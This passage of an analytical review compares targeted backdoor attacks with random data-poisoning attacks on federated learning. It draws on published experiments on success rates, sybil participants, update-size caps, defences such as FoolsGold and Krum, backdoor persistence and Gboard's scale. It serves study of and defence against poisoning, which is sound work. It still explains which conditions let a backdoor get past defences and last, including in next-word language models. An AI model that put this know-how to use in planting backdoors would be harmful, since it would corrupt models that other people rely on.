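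A model without any backdoor would probably have a success rate of about 10% on this test, because a tenth of the marked images seem to belong to the chosen class already. Han and colleagues do not say so, but this would explain why their best defence leaves a success rate of 12% with ten classes and only 0.6% on collections with 100 or 200 classes. Two malicious participants therefore raise the success rate by closer to 20 points than to 31.

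The targeted attack was therefore no harder than the random one on this system, measured by share of participants. This does not settle whether targeted poisoning is harder in general, because a random attacker who chose wrong labels carefully would probably have lowered accuracy further. The amounts of poisoned data also differed, though this favoured the random attackers.

The comparison gave a different result on other images. The next table shows results with four malicious participants out of 20. The "defended" columns show results with the FedMID defence, which roughly indicate how the model would do without an attack.

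| Collection | Classes | Accuracy, random labels | Same, defended | Backdoor success | Same, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67.8% | 74.8% | 51% | 12% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 90.6% | 93.0% | 22% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48% | 0.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 33.0% | 36.7% | 96% | 0.6% |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly on TinyImageNet but had practically no effect on images of house numbers, where the defended model scored nearly the same. Random labels lowered accuracy by a few points on every dataset. The random attack was therefore more predictable, since an attacker could not have known from the backdoor's results on one dataset how well it would work on another.

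No honest participant has images with the attacker's mark, so the attackers held all the marked images in every case, but this was still not enough on house numbers. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of documents, around 250, was enough to backdoor language models. That finding does not carry over to this setting, where each attacker had on average more than a thousand marked images.

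These results also weaken Shen and colleagues' suggestion that targeted attacks get harder as the number of classes grows, because the backdoor worked best with 200 classes. The number of classes may affect a backdoor, which uses a mark that honest images never carry, differently from an attack on ordinary traffic signs. But the number of classes alone evidently does not determine how hard a targeted attack is.

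On CIFAR-100, the success rate averaged 48% over the last ten rounds with a standard deviation of 48 points, which is possible only if the rate was close to 0% in some rounds and close to 100% in others. The backdoor must have switched on and off during training, perhaps depending on how many of the attackers the server had picked, so whether it would work in the finished model depended on when training stopped. The same attack lowered accuracy to 31% on average, while random labels lowered it to 43%.

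### Smaller contributions

Han and colleagues also varied the number of participants while keeping a fifth of them malicious. This tests the second half of Shen and colleagues' remark quite directly, because with more participants, each supplies a smaller share of the same images.

| Participants | Malicious | Backdoor success | Standard deviation over the last ten rounds | Accuracy, random labels | Same, defended |
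|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 53% | 7 points | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 64% | 5 points | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 51% | 25 points | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| 30 | 6 | 52% | 30 points | 55.8% | 59.6% |

Cutting each contribution from a fifth of the data to a thirtieth left the backdoor's average success rate almost unchanged, as expected from averaging when the attackers' combined share stays the same. The success rate was much less steady with 20 or 30 participants, possibly because each contribution was smaller. But the models with more participants had also learned less after 100 rounds, as their low accuracy shows even with a defence, and a half-trained model changes more from round to round.

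Random labels lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points with 5 or 10 participants and by 4 to 7 points with 20 or 30. Splitting the data among more participants did not make random poisoning harder either, and may have made it easier. These runs provide no evidence that small individual contributions protect a model against a coalition with a fixed share of the participants.

In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated learning, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues as evidence that a lone attacker's mislabelled data can be largely ineffective, because averaging may dilute their effect. They also write that federated learning makes data poisoning more likely, since any participant can corrupt its own data out of the server's sight. These claims are compatible because an attack can be easy to attempt and still have little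 effect.

The review's table of defences includes results that limit the argument from dilution. In tests by Uprety and Rawat in 2021, an attack on an ordinary federated system succeeded 38% of the time when 11% of the participants were malicious and 98% of the time when a third were. In Shen and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, a single attacker succeeded 3% of the time and nine attackers succeeded 79% of the time. Dilution protected the model against the single attacker, but the protection shrank quickly as the number of attackers grew.

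An attacker can also imitate a coalition by signing up several times. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested this with ten honest participants, each holding the images of a single digit. The fake participants held images of ones labelled as sevens.

| Fake participants | Ones read as sevens | Ones read correctly | Accuracy on the other digits |
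|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Two fake participants out of 12 made the model misclassify almost every 1, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 points. This attack comes much closer to the stricter definition of a targeted attack than Shen and colleagues' attack did, because it did so little harm to the other digits. Overall accuracy still fell by about 11 points because 1s make up roughly a tenth of all digits.

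The attack needed so few participants because only one honest participant held any ones. In a further test with up to nine attackers, Fung and colleagues found that success rose sharply as soon as the attackers outnumbered the honest participants who held the targeted digit. If 50 honest participants had held ones, the attacker would presumably have needed about 50 fake participants. An input's protection depends on how many honest participants have data on it, and the total number of participants matters only to the extent that it raises that number.

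Class sizes in real data can be very uneven. One dataset that Fung and colleagues used, a record of network traffic with 23 classes, has more than 280,000 examples of some classes and as few as five of others. By label count, an attacker could outweigh the honest data on the smallest classes with half a dozen examples. Fung and colleagues excluded backdoors and attacks on single inputs from their study because few or no honest participants hold data that oppose such attacks, which means the attacker does not need fake participants.

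Weighting each participant's update by their number of examples gives little extra protection. As Fung and colleagues point out, participants report that number themselves and can inflate it by copying their data.

### Which attacks defences catch

AUROR, a defence by Shen and colleagues, identifies participants whose updates differ from the rest. For each model parameter, it sorts the participants' values from the first ten passes of training into two groups. If the groups are far apart, it flags that parameter as a sign of an attack. It labels as malicious anyone who falls in the smaller group for more than half of the flagged parameters, and the server retrains the model without them.

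When the attackers poisoned all their data, AUROR identified every attacker, whether there were three, six or nine. In the retrained models, attack success rates fell below 5% and accuracy was at most 3 points lower than without an attack. The parameters that distinguished attackers from other participants were all in the network's last layer, which turns detected features into an answer. AUROR relies on the attackers being a minority and shifting the parameters in the same direction, as participants with a common target do.

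Attackers who poisoned less of their data were sometimes harder to find. At the lowest level of poisoning in the digit tests, AUROR detected between 0% and 74% of them on average, depending on how many there were. Shen and colleagues conclude that such attackers cannot achieve their goal because their success rate is low, but this depends on the goal. In those runs, the model read between 21% and 54% of fives as threes. That would be a poor result for an attacker who needs one particular image misread, but it could be enough for one who wants frequent errors on a type of road sign.

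Han and colleagues compared how several defences cope with both kinds of attack. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with four malicious participants out of 20. Accuracy without an attack or a defence was 75.1%.

| Defence | How it combines updates | Accuracy, random labels | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages them | 67.8% | 51% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 59.8% | 71% |
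| Multi-Krum | Drops the updates farthest from the rest | 72.8% | 40% |
| RFA | Takes a geometric median of whole updates | 72.7% | 45% |
| DnC | Drops statistical outliers | 72.4% | 36% |
| FedMID | Compares how the participants' models respond to the same random inputs | 74.8% | 12% |

Multi-Krum, RFA and DnC recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to random labels but left most of the backdoor's effect. The targeted attack was therefore harder to defend against on this collection, as it was on SpamBayes after screening. This is not a general rule, because the same three defences cut the backdoor's success from 48% to below 2% on CIFAR-100. Using the median increased the damage from both attacks.

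Another defence, Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another over many rounds. Fake participants in a targeted attack send similar updates because they all push the model toward the same mistake. In their tests with five fakes, FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate at or below 2% for every pair of digits. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other participant sent similar updates.

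FoolsGold made random poisoning more damaging in Han and colleagues' tests, where four participants with random labels brought accuracy down to 19%, compared with 68% under plain averaging. The honest participants probably looked alike to FoolsGold because their data overlapped, while those with random labels each looked different and so kept their influence. Fung and colleagues had designed FoolsGold only for targeted attacks and for participants whose data differ. A targeted attacker with many participants has to give them a shared goal, which can expose them, but a random attacker doesn't have to.

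The screening test that made random poisoning fail on SpamBayes is of little use here, because participants' data differ so much that lowering overall accuracy is no longer evidence of an attack. Fung and colleagues adapted the test to check whether each update improved the model on a balanced set of 10,000 digits, while five fake participants relabelled ones as sevens. In every round, all five fakes and every honest participant except the one with the ones, nine of the ten, got negative scores. An honest participant who holds only fours, for example, sends an update that improves the model on fours and worsens it on every other digit.

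Newer defences try to learn how honest participants' updates normally vary. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) have the server record the usual pattern of updates during a first phase assumed to be free of attacks, and later reject updates that do not fit. They report that this improves accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65%. The method depends on that assumption, which is hard to check when the server accepts unknown participants.

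Liu and Papadimitratos's defence examines the last layer for signs of which class the attackers are relabelling and as what. It uses the attackers' specific goal as a clue, which a random attack would not offer. They still consider untargeted data poisoning easier to notice, because a targeted attacker can pass for an honest participant with unusual data. After excluding a vehicle, their system also subtracts that vehicle's past updates from the model, because they expect the damage to persist after the attacker leaves.

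## Experiments in which participants also alter their updates

An attacker who alters its update directly can enlarge it to cancel the effect of averaging, which an attacker who corrupts only data cannot do. Comparing the two methods on the same target shows how much of the difficulty of targeted poisoning comes from being limited to corrupting data.

### One attacker and one image

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for a single picture. Ten participants split 60,000 small pictures of clothing and footwear between them, and all ten took part in every round. One participant wanted the shared model to classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

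The attacker held about 6,000 pictures and added as many as 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled "sneaker", but the shared model still classified the sandal correctly. When the attacker instead enlarged its update tenfold, the model misclassified the sandal with 93% confidence by the third round and 99% by the fourth. Accuracy on other pictures remained good.

Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned examples were enough when the data was pooled. They attribute the difference to averaging, which cut the attacker's update to a tenth of its size. But pooling dilutes an attacker's data just as much, so this can't be the whole explanation. Participants also made five passes through their data before each averaging step. The attacker's copy of the model probably learned the wrong label early in those passes, after which the mislabelled pictures hardly changed it. Averaging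 then moved the shared model only a tenth as far, and honest participants' training could undo the change in the next round. On pooled data, the mislabelled pictures would have continued to change the shared model until it misclassified the sandal.

If this is right, a lone participant in federated learning can have less effect than its share of the data suggests, which supports part of Shen and colleagues' remark about small contributions. This limit doesn't make targeted poisoning harder than random poisoning, because a lone participant with random labels would probably have achieved little too.

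### The share of participants each method needs

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* measured how many participants an attacker needs with each method. In one task, 100 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attacker wanted it to label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. Only the attacker had pictures of such cars. In the other task, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word.

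| Task and result | Malicious participants, altered updates | Malicious participants, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, similar high success rate | 1% | 20% |
| Word prediction, 50% success rate | 0.01% | 2.5% |

The paper's introduction gives different numbers for word prediction. There, the attack took 8 of 80,000 participants (0.01%) when they altered their updates and 400 (0.5%) when they only poisoned their data. Poisoning through data took 50 times as many participants by these numbers and 250 times as many by the others.

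Both methods had the same target, so its specificity can't explain these gaps. But the success rates are averages over 100 rounds, which favours altered updates. A single altered update raised the success rate to almost 100% immediately, while poisoned data worked slowly and had no visible effect after one round. Over a longer period, the attacker using poisoned data might have needed fewer participants.

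### Several conditions at once

Even a targeted attacker who can alter updates must make the model give the chosen wrong output while keeping it accurate on other inputs, or its operator may notice and discard it. The malicious update must also pass any checks or size limits the server applies. A random attacker faces the same restrictions but is trying to lower accuracy, so doesn't have to preserve it.

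Bhagoji and colleagues measured how the extra conditions affected the attack. Their simplest attack left the shared model accurate, but a server that tested the attacker's update by itself would have found it more than 10 points less accurate than the shared model. They then tried a version that also had to keep the update accurate and similar to honest participants' updates. The table shows the shared model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker.

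| Round | Simplest attack | Attack with the extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 17% |
| 3 | 93% | 34% |
| 4 | 99% | 88% |

The extra conditions delayed the attack by about a round but did not stop it. However, the attack targeted only one picture, and it may be harder to attack a broader target while keeping the model accurate on other inputs.

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict between the conditions. They simulated four agencies that train a model to recognise crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency tried to make the model classify these incidents as normal when the scene was dark. When it attacked continuously, the success rate peaked at 77.1% on average, but overall accuracy fell by 7.5 points. When it attacked only occasionally, the success rate peaked at 56.7% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy fluctuated by 2 or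 3 points even without an attack, so only the occasional attack would have been hard to notice.

The length of the altered update also depends on the target output. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the update that trained the model to complete a sentence with "amazing" had a length of 37. The length was 53 for "delicious", which is about a hundredth as common on Reddit, and 90 for "palatable", which is rarer still. A random attacker doesn't need to make the model produce an unlikely word. However, one altered update in the same paper planted ten backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one point. This update was longer than one that planted a single backdoor.

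The need to preserve accuracy can also help a targeted attacker get past a defence. Krum, the rule that uses the update closest to its neighbours, is designed to produce an accurate model, which a targeted attacker also wants. In one of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model remained accurate but misclassified the sandal.

### Limits on the size of updates

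A cap on update length removes the main advantage of altering updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* used about 100 handwritten digits from each of 3,383 people, and the server picked 30 of these people per round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by certain people as ones, while honest participants could hold correctly labelled sevens by the same people. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a cap of 5 did not stop it.

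The same experiments varied the number of attackers and the breadth of the goal. When 3.3% of participants were malicious, a round included one attacker on average, and at 0.33%, one round in ten did. The attack became much less effective when the malicious share fell below 1%. It also weakened as the number of people whose sevens it targeted rose from 10 to 50. With more people targeted, the attacker has to make the model misclassify more handwriting styles without harming its other predictions, and more examples from honest participants counteract the attack. The narrower goal was therefore easier, which conflicts with the reason Shen and colleagues gave for their ranking.

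*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) used the same digits and capped update length at 1.5 times the median. Without a cap, one attacker in every round could keep the attack's success rate above 95%. With the cap, the rate stayed near zero when up to two of the 30 participants in a round (6.6%) were malicious, but exceeded 50% when eight (26.7%) were. On CIFAR-10, with 40 participants per round, the rate was low with up to two attackers and exceeded 50% with 20.

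With this cap, poisoned data worked nearly as well as altered updates. Lycklama and colleagues call the difference small, although they put the largest gap at 40%. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports differences of 20-fold and more, but the attackers in that comparison could send updates of any size, so one attacker could outweigh all the honest participants in a round, as Blanchard and colleagues' proof about averages implies. A tight cap prevents this, so an attacker needs accomplices whether it poisons data or alters updates.

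Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested both situations with the same kind of backdoor, a small mark on the image. They made 10% of all participants malicious. These attackers either trained on poisoned data whenever the server picked them during 300 rounds, or sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round.

| Images and attack | Success without a cap | Success with a cap |
|---|---|---|
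| CIFAR-10, poisoned data over 300 rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Handwriting, poisoned data over 300 rounds | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged updates in one round | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Handwriting, enlarged updates in one round | 87.6% | 0.5% |

The cap on update size stopped the enlarged updates but did little against poisoned data. A cap most hinders a lone attacker or a very small group, because a coalition with a tenth of the participants does not need to enlarge its updates.

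Caps also protect rare inputs less than common ones. Lycklama and colleagues compared ordinary sevens with barred ones, which few honest participants in their data write. With a cap and one attacker in every round, the attack's success rate reached 50% on barred sevens after 75 rounds but stayed below 10% on ordinary sevens throughout. On photographs of one airline's planes, which were also rare, it took 500 rounds to reach 50%. Adding an artificial mark to common images made them behave like rare ones and raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photographs.

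### How targeted effects fade

A backdoor that works when the attacker leaves may stop working before anybody uses the model. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with the example of an attacker who raises a single parameter. If honest training also uses that parameter, any later round may lower it and erase the backdoor. If each round had a 5% chance of erasing it, the backdoor would have a 57% chance of surviving 11 rounds and a 29% chance of surviving 24.

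The table shows how long backdoors kept a success rate above 50% once only honest participants remained.

| Source and task | Honest rounds above 50% |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, word prediction, ordinary backdoor | About 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, word prediction, backdoor designed to last | 67 |
| Dao and colleagues, handwriting | 48 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 263 |

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary backdoor disappeared completely after 24 rounds. Dao and colleagues object that Zhang's team tested backdoors on the same examples the attacker had trained on, so the team's success rates may not apply to new inputs.

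Part of the variation comes from how the server applies updates. In each round, it can move the model all the way to the participants' average or only a fraction of the way. Dao and colleagues found that with larger steps, the model learned a backdoor faster but forgot it faster afterwards. The same number of rounds can therefore involve much more honest training in one system than in another.

Honest data on the target also affect how long an attack's effect lasts. After a single uncapped attack, Lycklama and colleagues' model recovered almost completely on ordinary sevens within a few rounds, but still misread barred sevens at least 200 rounds later. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, backdoors that used common sentences faded sooner than those that used unusual ones. Timing also matters. Early in training, honest updates are large and point in similar directions, so they quickly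 overwrite a backdoor. Later they mostly cancel out, and backdoors planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

A stronger effect can fade sooner than a weaker one. In one setting of Kaur and colleagues' surveillance experiment, the continuous attack's success rate fell below 25% for good after 53 honest rounds, while the weaker, occasional attack took 250 rounds to reach that point.

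None of these studies measured how fast the damage from random poisoning fades. It would probably fade quickly, because it mostly affects common inputs, which many honest participants have data on. How long the damage lasts is therefore a weak reason for calling targeted poisoning harder, except when the target is common and the attacker can't stay until training ends.

### Random attacks with altered updates

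In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) showed that random poisoning can succeed with little knowledge of the system. A fifth of the participants altered their updates without communicating with one another. Each could see only its own data and the successive versions of the shared model, and none knew how the server combined updates. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 95% to 14% when the server simply averaged the updates, but by 12 points when it took the median of each parameter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 77 points with averaging, which left the model no better than guessing, and by 26 points with the median.

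In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, a targeted attacker needed little more knowledge than a random one. It could not see the other participants' updates either, though guessing them from earlier rounds made the attack slightly faster. Unlike a random attacker, it needed the sandal picture in advance.

Being limited to poisoning data also hampers random attackers. Mouri and colleagues cite several studies in which data poisoning lowered overall accuracy only minimally. The large gap in effect between poisoning data and altering updates is therefore not evidence that targeted poisoning is harder than random poisoning.

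Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses*. They describe targeted attacks as "much weaker" than random ones because targeted attacks affect fewer inputs. This ranks the attacks by damage, and an attack that does less damage may be easier to carry out. They also warn that about 30% of the papers tested defences only on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which they consider unusually resistant to poisoning. Results on digits, including several of those above, may therefore make attacks look harder than they would be on other data.

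Lycklama and colleagues are among the few who tested both random and targeted attacks under the same caps on update length. Random attacks lowered accuracy by less than 6 points when the cap was tight, and became effective only when it reached about 30 times the median update length. Targeted attacks on common inputs already had significant success at 15 times the median. The random attacker apparently had to move the model further, so the same cap hampered it more. The comparison depends on what counts as success, since an attacker satisfied with a 5-point drop might have succeeded under a tighter cap. The random attackers in *XFED* did much more damage despite defences, but they made up 20% of participants, and most of the defences filtered or combined updates in other ways instead of simply capping their length.

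## Evidence at the scale of deployed systems

In most of the simulations so far, 10 to 100 participants trained a model and the attacker controlled at least a tenth of them. A phone keyboard's model is trained on data from millions of people, so an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of devices to control the same share.

### How large one participant's share is

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google's Gboard uses to suggest the next word or re-rank candidate words as someone types. Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and country, so each model draws on far fewer devices than Gboard's installations, which number about a billion. Each training round uses updates from at least 6,500 devices, and a timer on each phone keeps it from taking part again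 for two to six days. The table covers five of the next-word models.

| Model | Estimated devices | Rounds | Average times a device took part | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 4.2 | 8 |
| English, Britain | 2.4 million | 980 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 2.9 | 3 |
| English, United States | 15 million | 1,360 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 1.4 | 3 |

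Each average is 6,500 times the number of rounds, divided by the estimated number of devices. The averages are somewhat higher than Avent and colleagues' description of phone systems suggests, in which a device takes part at most once. One device still has very little influence, with about 0.015% of the weight in a round. Even a phone in Portugal that took part eight times supplied only one in 430,000 of the updates.

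Gboard also caps the length of each update and adds noise. In the British English model, the cap was 5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 35, about seven times the cap. A single device can therefore move the sum of updates by only a small amount compared with the noise. But if 0.1% of devices were malicious, an average round would include six or seven of them, and together they could move the sum by about 32 in one direction, nearly as much as the noise typically does. Honest updates do not cancel this shift if they do not affect the model's behavior on the target.

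The formal privacy guarantee is weaker protection than it sounds. For the models that re-rank words, ε is between 5.1 and 9.6. Even at the lower figure, the privacy bound would allow one participant to multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 169, though the real effect is probably far smaller. Xu and colleagues also have each phone apply the cap to its own update. This constrains an attacker who corrupts only data, but not necessarily one who has altered the software. A server that sees individual updates can apply the cap again. For two of the models, however, Google used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot check them one by one. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL to solve this problem.

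When a consortium of organisations trains a model together, each member holds a much larger share of the data. If ten drug companies contribute equal amounts, each holds 10%, which is about 43,000 times the share of the most active phone in Portugal. Hospitals differ greatly in size, so the largest member of a consortium of ten may hold much more than a tenth. An attacker who controls one such member can reach the shares used in most experiments without recruiting accomplices.

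### Random poisoning under production conditions

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that research on poisoning had ignored these differences. The leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, which would mean up to 250 million devices for an app with a billion installations.

Because Google trains Gboard models by language and country, an attacker would not need that many devices. A quarter of the devices behind a single model is between 0.2 and 4.2 million. Controlling that many is still implausible, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares realistic, up to 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. For the Gboard models above, these limits come to 830–16,600 devices for data poisoning and 83–1,660 for update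 poisoning. The limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of compromised phones.

Their argument is mainly about whether an attack would be worth the effort and expense. A cheap phone costs about $25, so 830 of them would cost about $21,000, which would not deter a determined attacker. But the attacker would also have to evade Google's checks for abuse and, for update poisoning, would need skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Somebody with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking clicks on advertisements. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10% or more of devices, but would probably also control the server and so have no need to poison anything.

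Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated random attacks at these shares. The table shows accuracy when the server simply averages the updates.

| Data | Participants | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Update poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

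Several details make these results less reassuring. The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. The figures above come from its introduction and imply drops of 2 and 10 points, while its results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for update poisoning. On the other two collections, 0.01% of the stated number of participants is less than one participant. Every reported accuracy is also the highest the model reached in any round, so if a model climbs to 80% and a single enormous update then ruins it, the recorded accuracy is still at least 80%. This is a useful measure of what an operator could recover by keeping the best version, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is when training ends.

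Round size also matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small drops to most rounds having no attacker, since their server picked only 25 to 50 participants at a time. If 0.01% of participants are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker when the server picks 50, and nearly half do when it picks 6,500, as Gboard's does. They also note that larger rounds make update poisoning worse under plain averaging, because one malicious participant is enough to stop the model from learning. Their result for undefended averaging therefore does not apply to a system with rounds as large as Gboard's.

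The results with simple defences are more relevant to Gboard, which caps updates. At the realistic shares, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point when the server used a cap, Multi-Krum, or a trimmed mean (which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging). A cap requires almost no computation and protected the model about as well as the elaborate rules. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants altering their updates, ten times the share considered realistic, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with a cap and not at all with the other two. Limiting how many examples each participant may use also defended effectively against data poisoning, which is stronger when attackers can train on far more data than honest participants.

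Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no effect in consortia. They tested a small percentage of malicious customers or patients whose bad data reached 50 organisations. In the most concentrated version, the malicious people all belonged to a few of those organisations. The researchers did not test a consortium of ten in which one member corrupts all its data, and they left out update poisoning by a member because contracts and professional security make it unlikely. Those are reasons to expect few attempts, but a member who made one would start with a large share of the data.

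### The opposite ranking

Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study random attacks partly because they consider them harder than targeted ones. They reason that a random attack has to affect arbitrary inputs, nearly all of them if possible, while a targeted attack needs to affect only a few. Shen and colleagues' paper and the surveys rank the two the other way around. A 2024 study of threat detection, described below, repeats the claim that random attacks are "more challenging to carry out", citing Shejwalkar and colleagues.

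As evidence, they write that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor in a federated system with the latest defences, while mislabelling as a random attack has no effect even on an undefended system. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the backdoor result comes from another team's experiments and the random-attack result from their own, with different shares of attackers. It also assumes that a random attacker wants a large drop in accuracy.

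Shejwalkar and colleagues also disagree with the usual view that random poisoning is easy to detect because it lowers accuracy, which operators already monitor. An operator who has never seen the model reach 85% accuracy may take 80% to be the best it can do, so a small drop could go unnoticed for a long time. Monitoring accuracy therefore helps mostly with large or sudden drops.

Their simulations cannot show how well a targeted attack would work in the same conditions. A drop of less than one point, which they treat as negligible, could hide complete failure on any kind of input that makes up less than 1% of the test set. The protections they tested hamper every attacker, but one who wants only a rare surname mistyped may have almost no honest data to overcome.

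### What participants cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) consider systems where the operator cannot, and compare the cost of creating fake participants with the cost of taking over real ones. They assume that a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera or a router, costs $1, and that one in a hundred such devices runs the app under attack. An attacker who needs 100 real participants must therefore buy 10,000 devices, while an attacker who uses fake participants can install the app on any device.

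They measured random attacks that used altered updates on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants, counting both honest and compromised ones. The table shows results when 10% of participants were malicious and the server used a tight cap. In a similar set-up without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues' model reached 86.6% accuracy.

| Malicious participants | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
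| 1 real and 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 real and 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 real and 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 real | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The attacker spent about $100 and did roughly three-quarters of the damage that $10,000 would buy. The price difference comes almost entirely from the assumption that only 1% of devices run the app. If half did, 100 real participants would cost $200 instead of $10,000. The damage at each level does not depend on the prices. It was severe even with a cap because the attacker controlled a tenth of the participants, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. Their finding that a cap is enough protection holds only where the operator can keep fake participants out.

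Real data made the attack more effective. Fake participants had no information about the honest data, while the mixed groups used examples from their few real participants to make their updates more harmful. The difference was larger when the server used the median of each parameter, with accuracy at 49% with fakes alone and 33% with 100 real participants. Here a random attacker also benefited from knowledge of the data, which is often described as something only a targeted attacker needs.

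Mozaffari and colleagues did not test targeted attacks. A participant costs the same whether the attack is targeted or random, so the attack that needs fewer participants is less expensive. Fung and colleagues needed only two fake participants among 12 to make a model misread a digit that only one honest participant had examples of. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on every digit cannot expect so few honest participants to counteract the attack.

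### Detecting spam and malware

Security companies have reason to worry about poisoning because the messages and programs they classify often come from their adversaries. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one model to detect spam in text messages and another to detect malicious Android apps. Malicious participants swapped the labels on all their data, so that spam was labelled legitimate and vice versa. The server averaged the updates without any defence.

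| Malicious participants | Accuracy drop, spam | Accuracy drop, malware |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 9.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 30% | 41.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 40% | 98.6 points | 8.0 points |

With up to 5% of participants malicious, the share that Bi and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, the drop was at most 0.14 points. Beyond that, it grew steeply for spam. With 40% malicious, the spam model got nearly every message wrong, which means it had learned the attackers' swapped labels. Based on a simple count of labels, this would be expected at 50%, but participants held different amounts of data, so the malicious 40% may have held more or less than 40% of the messages.

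Attackers who poisoned only part of their data did much less damage than those who poisoned all of it. Accuracy on spam fell by 0.8 points when 40% of participants swapped a quarter of their labels, and by 4 points when they swapped half. When 30% of participants were malicious, Multi-Krum reduced the damage from 42 points to about 2.

Bi and colleagues also simulated a consortium of 20 organisations, so each member made up 5%. One member that swapped all its labels lowered accuracy on spam by 0.06 points, which is almost no general harm, even though nothing limited its update. Two such members lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, four by 6.6 and six by 20. A single malicious member of a five-organisation consortium would make up 20% of the membership, the same share as the four in this simulation. The simulation is better evidence about consortia than Shejwalkar and colleagues' test, because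 here a whole organisation was malicious.

Altered updates did less harm than swapped labels when there were many attackers. With 30% of participants malicious, the strongest of the three methods for altering updates lowered accuracy on spam by 2.4 points, while swapping labels lowered it by 42. All three methods keep malicious updates close to honest ones to get past defences. This limits the damage, and it brought no benefit here because the server in this test had no defences. With 1% malicious, the order was reversed, and altered updates lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

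Bi and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, and a drop of 0.14 percentage points means about one more misclassified message in every 700. A spammer whose campaign makes up less than that share of the traffic could get every message through without causing a larger drop.

### Targeted attacks under realistic conditions

Researchers' definitions of a small number of attackers vary widely. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) gives 0.01% to 10% of participants as its example, a range that covers both a few hundred phones in a network of several million and one hospital in ten.

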